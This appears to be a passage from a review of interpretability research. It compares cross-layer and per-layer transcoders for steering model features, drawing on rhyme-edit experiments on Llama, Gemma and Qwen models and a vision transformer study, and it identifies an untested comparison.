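*Planning or Improvisation?* steered rhymes with both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. On Llama 3.2 1B, a per-layer transcoder raised the probability of the substitute word by 0.986, so this edit did not require features that write to many layers. On Gemma 2 2B, the edit failed with the five top-ranked features from each kind of transcoder, but an earlier CLT edit on the same model had worked with features chosen by a different rule. This suggests that the choice of features can matter more than the kind of transcoder. In one Qwen3 model, replacing a single added feature changed the edit's effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

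These rhyme edits also provide little evidence about removing concepts. At the token where the edits worked, none of the features the researcher suppressed or added was active beforehand. Ablating them there would have changed nothing, so the effect came entirely from pushing the model along their decoder directions.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders as replacements for the MLPs in an image classifier, but did not test concept edits. CLTs matched or slightly outperformed per-layer transcoders when the replacement applied only to the token that summarises the image, and the two were comparable when it applied to every token. Both stayed close to the original model's accuracy when they replaced only the MLPs in late layers, and both did worse when they replaced the MLPs in every layer.

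Researchers test edits to single features with ordinary SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, clamps one SAE feature at a chosen value. A direct test of cross-layer editing would clamp one CLT or crosscoder feature and, separately, its matches in a per-layer stack, keeping the reconstruction error in both. It would then compare unrelated abilities at an equal change in the target behaviour. No such test appears to exist yet, either for clamping a concept or for removing one.
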